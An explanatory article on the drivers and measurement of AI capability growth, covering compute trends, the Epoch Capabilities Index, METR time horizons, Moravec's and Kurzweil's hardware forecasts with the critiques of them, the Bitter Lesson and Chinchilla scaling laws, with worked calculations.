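# What drives the growth of machine intelligence: computing power, data, algorithms, and sensing and acting in the world

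## What are the drivers, and how is growth in AI capability measured?

Machine intelligence is the ability of computer systems to do things that take intelligence in people, such as writing a program, proving a theorem or finding a way across a cluttered room. Much of the recent progress has come from large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and produce text of their own. Researchers broadly agree that computing power, data, better algorithms and the money that pays for them drive this progress, but they disagree about how much each one matters and how long the trends can continue. Some expect capability to keep growing with computing power. Others hold that intelligence grows out of sensing and acting in a physical world, and that text and arithmetic can produce only limited progress.

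### How a model is made and run

A language model is a very large formula containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The parameters start out random, so at first the output is gibberish.

The first stage of training is pretraining. Software feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Grammar, facts and some kinds of reasoning all help with prediction, so the model learns them.

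The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a score and adjusts to score higher. For example, a model might write many attempts at a mathematics problem while a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. This is easiest when a computer can check the results, which is one reason models have improved so much at mathematics and code.

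Once training ends, the parameters usually stay fixed. To answer a question, the model produces one token, adds it to the text so far, and produces the next. Reasoning models produce many tokens of intermediate reasoning before they answer, which takes more computation.

The data are the text and the practice problems. The algorithms are the design of the formula, the rule for adjusting it and the rest of the training recipe. Computing power, or compute, is the amount of arithmetic that all of this takes. A laboratory can change one of these inputs and leave the others alone. For example, a better adjustment rule gives a better model from the same text and chips.

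The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Total FLOP measures the size of a computation, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a machine. Training compute is the total FLOP used to build a model, including the reinforcement learning stage when outsiders know how much compute it used. Inference compute is the FLOP the finished model uses each time it runs, including for any reasoning it writes out. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six FLOP per parameter per token, so training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Running a model takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, so a 1,000-token answer from the same model takes around 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. That is a tiny fraction of the training compute, though popular models generate a great many answers.

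The training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to the *Trends in AI* dashboard from Epoch AI, a research group. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Those two rates multiply to roughly five. The periods don't match exactly, but this suggests that most of the growth in compute has come from higher spending, and a smaller share from cheaper computation.

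Algorithmic progress has no natural unit, so researchers measure it in compute. The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed to reach a given performance. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by all the gains so far. Suppose a laboratory trains one model with 10²⁴ FLOP and another a year later with 5 × 10²⁴. In between, its researchers find one improvement that halves the compute they need (a gain of 2) and another that cuts it by a third (a gain of 1.5). Together these give a gain of 3. The new model's effective compute is therefore 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, fifteen times the first model's, although its training compute is only five times as large.

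That multiplication is valid only if the improvements don't interfere with each other and help a large model as much as a small one. Some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that their gain changes with the amount of training compute, so a single factor can't describe their gain at every scale.

### A definition nobody can compute

AI capability is harder to measure than these inputs because intelligence has no agreed unit. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions from psychologists and others and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent here is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Nobody can explain a goal in words to a dog or a simple program, so the agent learns its goal through rewards, as in reinforcement learning.

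Their formal version is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment, V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect there, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. The formula applies equally to a fly, a robot and a chatbot. It is also impossible to evaluate exactly: there are infinitely many environments, and no general procedure exists for finding the shortest program.

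IQ is poorly suited to machines because it is a position within a population. Legg and Hutter point out that machines can differ from one another by many orders of magnitude, and that the population shifts as the technology advances. They also note that most intelligence tests pose one-off problems and so measure the ability to learn only indirectly. Most AI benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule) have the same limitation. The two best-known measures of AI progress draw on such benchmarks, and they cover only what a system can do at a keyboard, which is a small part of the range of environments in the definition.

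### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Models tend to reach the top of any single benchmark within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, so one benchmark can't track progress for long. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one scale (41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*).

The joining method comes from educational testing, where it goes by the name of item response theory. Say two pupils sit different exams. Their marks alone don't settle who is better. But if enough other pupils have sat both exams, a statistician can work out which exam is harder and adjust the marks. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to AI, with models as the pupils and benchmarks as the exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score:

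score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, a model with a capability of 140 should score 25% and a model at 150 should score 72%. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, the same models should score 39% and 59%.

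Software estimates every C, D and α together by finding the values that best fit the whole table of results. It uses only benchmark scores, not release dates or training compute. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) is at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) is at 150.

An ECI of 150 therefore means nothing on its own, and Epoch AI acknowledges that scores are informative only when models are compared. A model that excels in a narrow field can still score low, and developers can inflate scores by tuning their models to popular benchmarks. A single difficulty scale also suits AI models better than it suits models and people together, since some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for machines, as *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out.

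### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts.

The procedure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* begins with people. METR pays professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. AI models then attempt the same tasks several times each, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Finally METR fits a curve for each model, which METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) writes as

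chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon and β controls how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. This is nearly the ECI formula, with the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty. If β is 1 and the logarithms are natural ones, a model with a one-hour horizon has an even chance of succeeding at a one-hour task, a one-in-three chance at a two-hour task and a one-in-five chance at a four-hour task.

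A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person; the model usually finishes them much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so the model's chances on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

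The bigger gap is between these tasks and ordinary work. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the human times are for a capable newcomer, who would be slower than someone who already knows the project. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison combines several estimates, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but noise is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

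The human times are also uncertain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's value instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this kind of uncertainty through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

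METR's 2025–26 task set also had too few long tasks, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newer evidence. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

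### Straight lines and curves

Growth is linear when a quantity rises by the same amount each year, and exponential when it multiplies by the same factor each year, so its doubling time stays constant. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, growth is faster than exponential. An extreme case is the hyperbolic curve, which Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) writes as y = a + b/(t₀ − t). It goes to infinity as the date approaches a finite t₀, which is why people associate it with a technological "singularity".

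Which of these describes AI depends on what goes on the vertical axis. When the ECI launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, by Epoch AI's estimate. Take an imaginary series of models that gains 10 points a year:

| Year | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 10 minutes |
| 1 | 140 | 40 minutes |
| 2 | 150 | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 3 | 160 | 10 hours 40 minutes |

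For the same models, the scores in the ECI column rise linearly while the time horizons in the horizon column grow exponentially. By the same conversion between scores and horizons, exponential growth in ECI scores would mean faster-than-exponential growth in horizons measured in hours.

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that neither picture is right. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. If minutes measured capability directly, that one upgrade would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis suspects that the exponential has more to do with people than with AI, because the time people need rises very steeply as tasks get harder for them. A mathematics student may take thousands of times longer over an exam problem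 than over a multiplication, but no one would say that the problem takes thousands of times the ability.

The ECI has a similar problem, because its formula counts a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark as the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%. This follows from Epoch AI's choice of an S-shaped curve, and other curves can fit the scores just as well. Lewis grants that a different curve would mostly change the details rather than the overall trend. The more serious objection is that even a perfect measure of how well models answer benchmark questions might not measure their capability.

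In the horizon's defense, hours of skilled work mean something outside the test, and the exponential trend is a real finding because, as Nguyen and Fithian stress, release dates play no part in estimating the horizons. But their reanalysis shows that equal multiples of human time aren't equally hard steps for AI. Tasks that take people from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps.

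The claim that intelligence is growing exponentially is incomplete until someone names the measure. There is good evidence, for example, that the length of software task that models complete half the time has grown exponentially. The order of models on a scale is more reliable than the distances between them, because stretching or squeezing the scale never changes which of two models is ahead or whether they are tied. Compute-equivalent gains rely only on this order. To find one, a researcher picks a level of performance and compares the FLOP that two methods need to reach it, which doesn't require a unit of intelligence.

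## Why did people expect machine intelligence to follow the growth of computing power?

People were forecasting AI from the price of computers long before the ECI or time horizons existed. One of the most detailed forecasts came from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he estimated how much computing power would match a brain, then used a century of computer prices to predict when a machine that fast would be cheap. He measured computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is one simple step such as adding two numbers.

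### From the retina to the brain

Nobody knew how to count the computations in a whole brain. Moravec therefore started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. The retina sends about a million signals down the optic nerve, each marking an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and it refreshes them about ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions to make one such detection. So matching the retina takes

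1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimeter as the retina, matching all of it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. This estimate assumes an efficient program that gets the same results as the brain, and simulating every neuron would take more.

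Supercomputers in 1998 could do a few million MIPS, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and Moravec thought nobody would use one to imitate a single person. He therefore looked for the date when enough computing power to match a brain would cost about $1,000. Computing power had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. AI researchers in 1998 typically had about 500 MIPS, which is 17 or 18 doublings short of the 100 million MIPS he estimated for a brain. The gap would close around 2016 if power doubled every year and around 2024 if it doubled every 18 months, and Moravec forecast that it would close in the 2020s.

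The estimate of the brain's computing power had already risen a hundredfold. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that a count of switching operations in the brain gave 10¹² operations per second in the early 1970s. The retina method gave 10¹³ in the mid-1980s, when Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons, and 10¹⁴ in the 1990s, when he scaled up by volume. A hundredfold increase is fewer than seven doublings, so if computing power doubles every one to two years, it delays the forecast date by only 7 to 13 years.

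### Did programs improve as machines got faster?

The brain estimate is useful only if capability follows computing power. Moravec's first evidence was computer vision, where 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow a complicated gray patch, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. Programs could already find objects in clutter at 10 MIPS, but they took about an hour, so he expected the task to become practical at 10,000 MIPS.

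Programs for reading text and recognizing speech had also improved as computers got faster. Good programs for reading printed text appeared when common computers reached 10 MIPS, and they used hand-made detectors for parts of letters. Programs that learned unusual typefaces from examples appeared above 100 MIPS. Sphinx II, a 1992 speech recognizer, ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of specialized circuitry. It had learned from hundreds of hours of recordings and could recognize several thousand words from any English speaker.

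Moravec also had an explanation for why AI had disappointed people for so long. Computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs were stuck at about 1 MIPS because the budget for each research machine shrank as fast as prices did. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) reports that AI researchers used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. After 1990 the computing power available to AI researchers doubled every year, and robots began to drive across the country.

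Chess was the big exception. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, and chess programs improved throughout those three decades. This suggests that computing power mattered, but chess also has fixed rules and a clear score, and it attracted talented chip designers. Moravec's account of the progress includes a handful of good ideas and stored opening moves, as well as a ten-million-fold increase in the number of moves the machines could explore.

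Moravec also used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so at chess Deep Blue matched an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, one-thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could use his brain for chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. But he had no independent measurement of that efficiency, and one-third or one-thousandth might have seemed just as plausible.

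### Processors or knowledge?

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, objected that Moravec had picked his examples from the wrong fields. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision, speech and handwriting because they thought progress there was limited by processors. They worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew. If they were right, faster computers would help little with those problems.

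Moravec replied that the founders of AI had made a giant mistake by trying to copy only the conscious surface of thought. He argued that most human intuition is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would also speed up acquiring that knowledge. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got enormous computers, but maintained that computing power was what limited the pace of progress at the time. He expected a commercial robot industry to pay for the extra experiments and data gathering.

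Hanson's second objection was that if progress depends on the computer each researcher has, it would make sense to fire most of the researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a small model in which 1,000 researchers each cost $100,000 a year and each have a 100-MIPS computer that costs the same. Computing power per dollar doubles every year, so each researcher has 100 million MIPS in year 20. Firing half of them and spending the savings on hardware brings that forward to year 19, and firing all but ten brings it forward to year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then, because he thought discoveries depend partly on luck, and therefore on the number of attempts.

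That answer makes researchers a separate input. Hanson pointed out that the model still needed a formula for how fast a given number of people and machines make discoveries. Without one, the model can't rule out the absurd plan of stopping all research now and hiring millions of researchers on the day the hardware becomes cheap.

Later developments suggest that both men were partly right about knowledge. Programs did need a great deal of it, but engineers didn't have to type it in. A language model acquires much of its knowledge by predicting text, so more computing power can give it more knowledge as long as there is enough text to learn from. Moravec's examples from reading and speech were early signs of this.

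Another commentator, Wlodzislaw Duch, thought a machine needed both speed and the right structure. Duch cited the Fifth Generation project, which had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would make but had produced little. Moravec responded that scale still mattered more than most researchers believed. He argued that a human brain is only about 1,000 times larger than a mouse's, while the computers used in AI had fallen short of human brainpower by a factor of a hundred million.

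### Is the retina a fair sample of the brain?

Anders Sandberg disputed Moravec's estimate itself in the same commentary. The retina is flat, regular and highly optimized, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might do far more computing. Sandberg instead started from the cortex's columns, of which there are about 10⁸, each a cluster of around 100 neurons. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are 10¹⁴ links, and at 100 signals per second each, they carry 10¹⁶ signals per second. At one instruction per signal, that is 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

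Sandberg also preferred to scale up from the retina by number of neurons rather than by volume. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, whereas Moravec got a factor of 100,000 from volume. Sandberg's method therefore gives only 1 to 10 million MIPS, which suggests that Moravec's figure was too high, although Sandberg concluded that it was too low.

Moravec agreed that the retina was untypical and said he would have used another structure if anyone had written programs that matched one. He defended using volume by arguing that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, so it should maximize the computing done per unit of tissue. His estimate could be too high if the importance of vision made the retina unusually dense in computation, or too low if the need to stay transparent limited that density. He rejected counting signals because the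 same number of signals can do very different amounts of useful work.

This is a fair defense of the method, but it doesn't narrow the uncertainty, because neither man had a brain region besides the retina to test the method on.

### Kurzweil and accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) argued more broadly that technological change is exponential and that the rate of exponential growth is itself growing. He predicted that the 21st century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the 2001 rate. Within a few decades, he wrote, machine intelligence would surpass human intelligence, leading to the "Singularity", a rupture in human history.

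The mathematics is in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). Let V be the computing speed that a given amount of money buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to speed:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Its solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), which is exponential growth. So in this model, growth is no faster than exponential even though computers help to design better computers.

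Growth accelerates because Kurzweil further assumes that the resources devoted to computing, N, also grow exponentially, and that knowledge, W, grows in proportion to N times V. The percentage growth rate of knowledge then rises exponentially too, so knowledge follows a double exponential, whose doubling time keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Kurzweil also considers equations in which knowledge grows at a rate set by a power of itself greater than one, such as dW/dt = W². If W starts at 1, the first doubling takes half a unit of time, the next a quarter and the next an eighth, so W becomes infinite after one unit of time. Kurzweil rejects this version because matter and energy appear to be finite.

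Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, wrote a skeptical series about predictions of a singularity. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he explained that a literal singularity needs an infinite growth rate, which exponential growth doesn't provide. A bank account that pays 1% a year grows exponentially, as does computing power at 60% a year. Felten also wrote that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that human population growth had risen from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1% and 1%. He agreed that growth rates can't rise forever, but thought most people would count a large further increase as a singularity.

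In a follow-up for Princeton CITP, Felten questioned the feedback itself. Chess ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for over 30 years while computing power grew exponentially. If designing better machines is like chess, intelligence might grow in proportion to its own logarithm, and there would be no explosion. The four possibilities differ only in how improvement depends on what already exists:

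| Rate of improvement is proportional to | Resulting growth |
|---|---|
| The logarithm of the current level | Slightly faster than linear |
| The current level | Exponential |
| The current level times exponentially growing resources | Double exponential |
| The square of the current level | Infinite at a finite date |

Chess ratings have the same problem as the ECI, which makes the chess example weaker than it looks. A 100-point lead means an expected score of 64%, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor. So when ratings rise linearly, the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. But Felten needed only to show that an explosion isn't guaranteed, and the equations support that. Kurzweil's assumption that knowledge grows in proportion to computing speed needs its own evidence.

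### Was the hardware trend real?

These expectations assumed that computing power grew as regularly as people said. The usual evidence was Moore's Law, named after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel. In 2002 Ilkka Tuomi argued in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that the popular versions of the law had never been true. In 1965 Moore wrote that the number of components on the chips with the lowest cost per component was doubling every year. In 1975 he switched to the most complex chips and predicted a doubling every two years, not the 18 months often attributed to him.

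Tuomi also found no steady doubling time in the data. The number of transistors on Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, then every 33 months, then every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. MIPS ratings took just over three years to double. In studies available around 1990, quality-adjusted computer prices fell 20 to 30% a year, halving about every 23 to 37 months. Because growth compounds, a one-year doubling time gives about 100 million times as much growth over four decades as a three-year one.

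Kurzweil's formula, however, uses calculations per second per $1,000 rather than transistor counts. He fitted it to machines from the whole twentieth century, and one chip technology can slow down while another takes over. Tuomi's price data are mixed. Processor prices fell by an average of 35% a year between 1985 and 1996, halving about every 19 months, although the annual drop varied from 12% to 66%. Whole computers got cheaper more slowly, but their price also covers screens and disks.

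Tuomi's more lasting objection is that "computing power" has no single meaning. A chip can be fast for one kind of program and slow for another, so forecasters have to specify the kind of computing that AI will use.

### The Bitter Lesson

Many AI researchers know the case for computing power from *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, which makes adding their own expertise one of the few ways to improve a program. This helps at first, but computation keeps getting cheaper, and over a period slightly longer than a typical project, a simpler method that can use the extra computation overtakes theirs.

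Sutton's examples include chess, where deep search beat programs built around human understanding of the game, and Go, where search and self-play did the same 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on human knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed features.

Sutton's claim is about which methods win as computation gets cheaper. He gives no date for human-level AI, no estimate of the brain and no formula for how much capability a given amount of computing produces, so the essay is better evidence about where to look for improvements than about how fast they will come. The lesson could be right even if progress were slow. Ideas still matter, since somebody had to invent the methods that scale. Sutton's examples are all successes, and he acknowledges that even the vision networks keep some built-in structure.

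### How the forecast turned out

Moravec's hardware forecast was fairly accurate. The FPS Review reported that Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale on January 30, 2025 for $1,999. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* gives its maximum speed as 104.8 trillion FLOP per second at standard precision. Counting one FLOP as one instruction, that is about 105 million MIPS, slightly above Moravec's target of 100 million. The card alone cost twice the $1,000 he had in mind, but it went on sale well within the decade he named.

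The comparison is rough because the figure is a peak that real programs seldom reach. A graphics chip reaches it by doing the same operation on many numbers at once, which suits neural networks but not every program, as Tuomi's objection would suggest. For the less precise arithmetic that AI models tolerate, Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* page lists 3,352 trillion operations per second. But the card's 32 gigabytes of memory are about one three-thousandth of what Moravec thought a brain-sized program would need.

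According to Moravec, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS in 1990. In 2025 it bought about 52 million MIPS on this card, so the computing power that $1,000 buys doubled about every 16 months over those 35 years. By this calculation, growth was slightly faster than the popular 18-month rule.

Kurzweil's faster curve did much worse. The formula in the 2005 appendix is

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

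The double exponential projection reaches 10¹⁶, Kurzweil's estimate for a brain, in 2023. For 2025 it gives about 5 × 10¹⁶, roughly 1,000 times what the card provides at standard precision and 30 times what the card provides at low precision. Computing kept getting cheaper exponentially, but the doubling time didn't keep shrinking as the projection required.

Moravec's success confirms the price trend far more than it confirms the estimate of the brain's computing power. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, Kurzweil multiplied the number of neurons by the connections per neuron and the computations per second at each connection. He got 2 × 10¹⁶ computations per second, close to Sandberg's figure. In 2005 he estimated that simulating every neuron in detail would take 10¹⁹ per second. A card that does 10¹⁴ operations per second can't show which of these estimates is right, because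 nobody knows the best program to run on it.

Moravec was less accurate about the economics. When another commentator, David Villa, asked why nobody would spend $20 million on a machine as powerful as the brain, Moravec replied that it would really cost hundreds of millions and that too few people believed it would pay off. He preferred to wait for prices to fall. Instead, companies spent heavily on large models years before home computers caught up, and higher spending accounts for most of the recent growth in training compute. Moravec had already given one reason such spending can be profitable, which is that engineers can train a program once on a big computer and copy it to any number of machines.

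Moravec imagined factory computers with 1,000 times the power of the one inside a robot. He was right that the factory would need more computing power than the robot, but 1,000 times is too small a gap for today's models. The earlier example was a 100-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens. At 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the arithmetic for a 1,000-token answer from that model takes two seconds, while training it would take about 1,900 years. A factory computer 1,000 times faster would still need almost two years to train it.

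The estimate was meant for humanlike robots, which didn't arrive when the hardware did. In 1998 Moravec expected robots to move and perceive about as well as lizards by 2010. In 2004 he estimated that the computers on a new self-navigating vehicle had about the brainpower of a guppy. He did foresee that hand-eye coordination would be among the last human skills machines would match, long after arithmetic and chess, an observation now known as Moravec's paradox.

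## How much capability does more computing power buy?

Moravec, Kurzweil and Sutton all expected more computing power to make machines more capable, but none of them had a tested formula for how much. Language model researchers now have part of the answer in scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how a model's error falls as its size, data or training compute grows. The best-known scaling laws describe pretraining.

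Researchers call this error the loss. They calculate it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token in a text, then averaging the results. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of 0, and one that gave every correct token 14% would have a loss of about 2.

### A formula for pretraining

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted this formula to the results:

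loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the extra error from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the extra error from training on a limited amount of text. Together, these two terms are the reducible error. A and B set the size of the terms, while a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, so doubling the parameters cuts the first term by 21% and doubling the text cuts the second by 18%.

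By the earlier rule of thumb, training compute is C ≈ 6ND, so with a fixed budget, a larger model must train on fewer tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues also trained models of different sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets. As size increased, the loss fell and then rose, and the size with the lowest loss was the best for that budget. The best size and the best amount of text both grew roughly as the square root of compute.

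*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had shown that loss falls predictably as model size, data and compute increase, but it recommended training very large models on relatively little text. With ten times the compute, its advice was to make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this advice, recommending that both be multiplied by about 3.2.

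They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters and should shrink as training nears its end. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and measured losses partway through long runs. The learning rate was still high at those points, so training on less text looked less effective than it was.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice against Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks and beat Gopher by more than 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reports that the better balance between model size and data helped as much as multiplying compute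 by 1.75 to 4, depending on the scale.

### What ten times the compute buys

Chinchilla's training took about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion = 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. With the published constants, its loss should be

1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

If a laboratory has ten times the compute and splits the increase evenly between parameters and tokens, each grows by the square root of ten. The size term then falls to 0.056 and the data term to 0.118. The table also includes a second tenfold increase.

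| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.247 | 1.94 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.175 | 1.86 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.124 | 1.81 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the remaining reducible error. The first increase cuts it by 0.072 and the second by only 0.051, although the second adds ten times as much compute. Halving the reducible error takes about a hundred times the compute. Returns diminish steeply, but in the formula more compute always reduces the error.

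The constants are less certain than their decimal places suggest. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the colors of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the original fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding made the published constants less accurate still. The published constants imply that about 70 tokens per parameter is best, while the new ones are consistent with the 20 that Chinchilla used. With the new constants, ten times the compute cuts reducible error by 34%, slightly more than with the published ones.

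The form of the equation could also be improved. *Skaling* (2026) and *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) examine a version that raises the sum of the size and data terms to a further power, so that the benefit of extra text depends on the size of the model. In most of the comparisons in *Skaling*, this version predicted unseen runs better than the original formula. In one test far outside the fitted range, its error was about a sixth of the original's, but in another the two were nearly equal. The practical advice has held up better than the exact numbers, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that advice robust.

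That advice is about getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget, but developers also pay to run their models. They therefore often train a small model, which is cheaper to run, on far more text than the formula recommends. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

### From lower error to new abilities

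In the example, ten times the compute lowers the total loss by less than 4%, but small falls in loss can go with large gains in ability. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, a difference of less than 3%, yet Chinchilla did much better on the exam.

One reason is that the loss is an average over all tokens. Many are easy for any decent model, and others are impossible to predict. The tokens that depend on following an argument or getting a sum right are a small share of the text, so a model can get much better at them while the average barely changes.

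Long tasks also magnify small differences. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that makes a mistake on 2% of steps will finish the task 13% of the time. Cutting its error rate by 30%, to 1.4%, raises that to 24%, and cutting it to 1% raises it to 37%. This is only an illustration, because mistakes per step aren't the same as loss.

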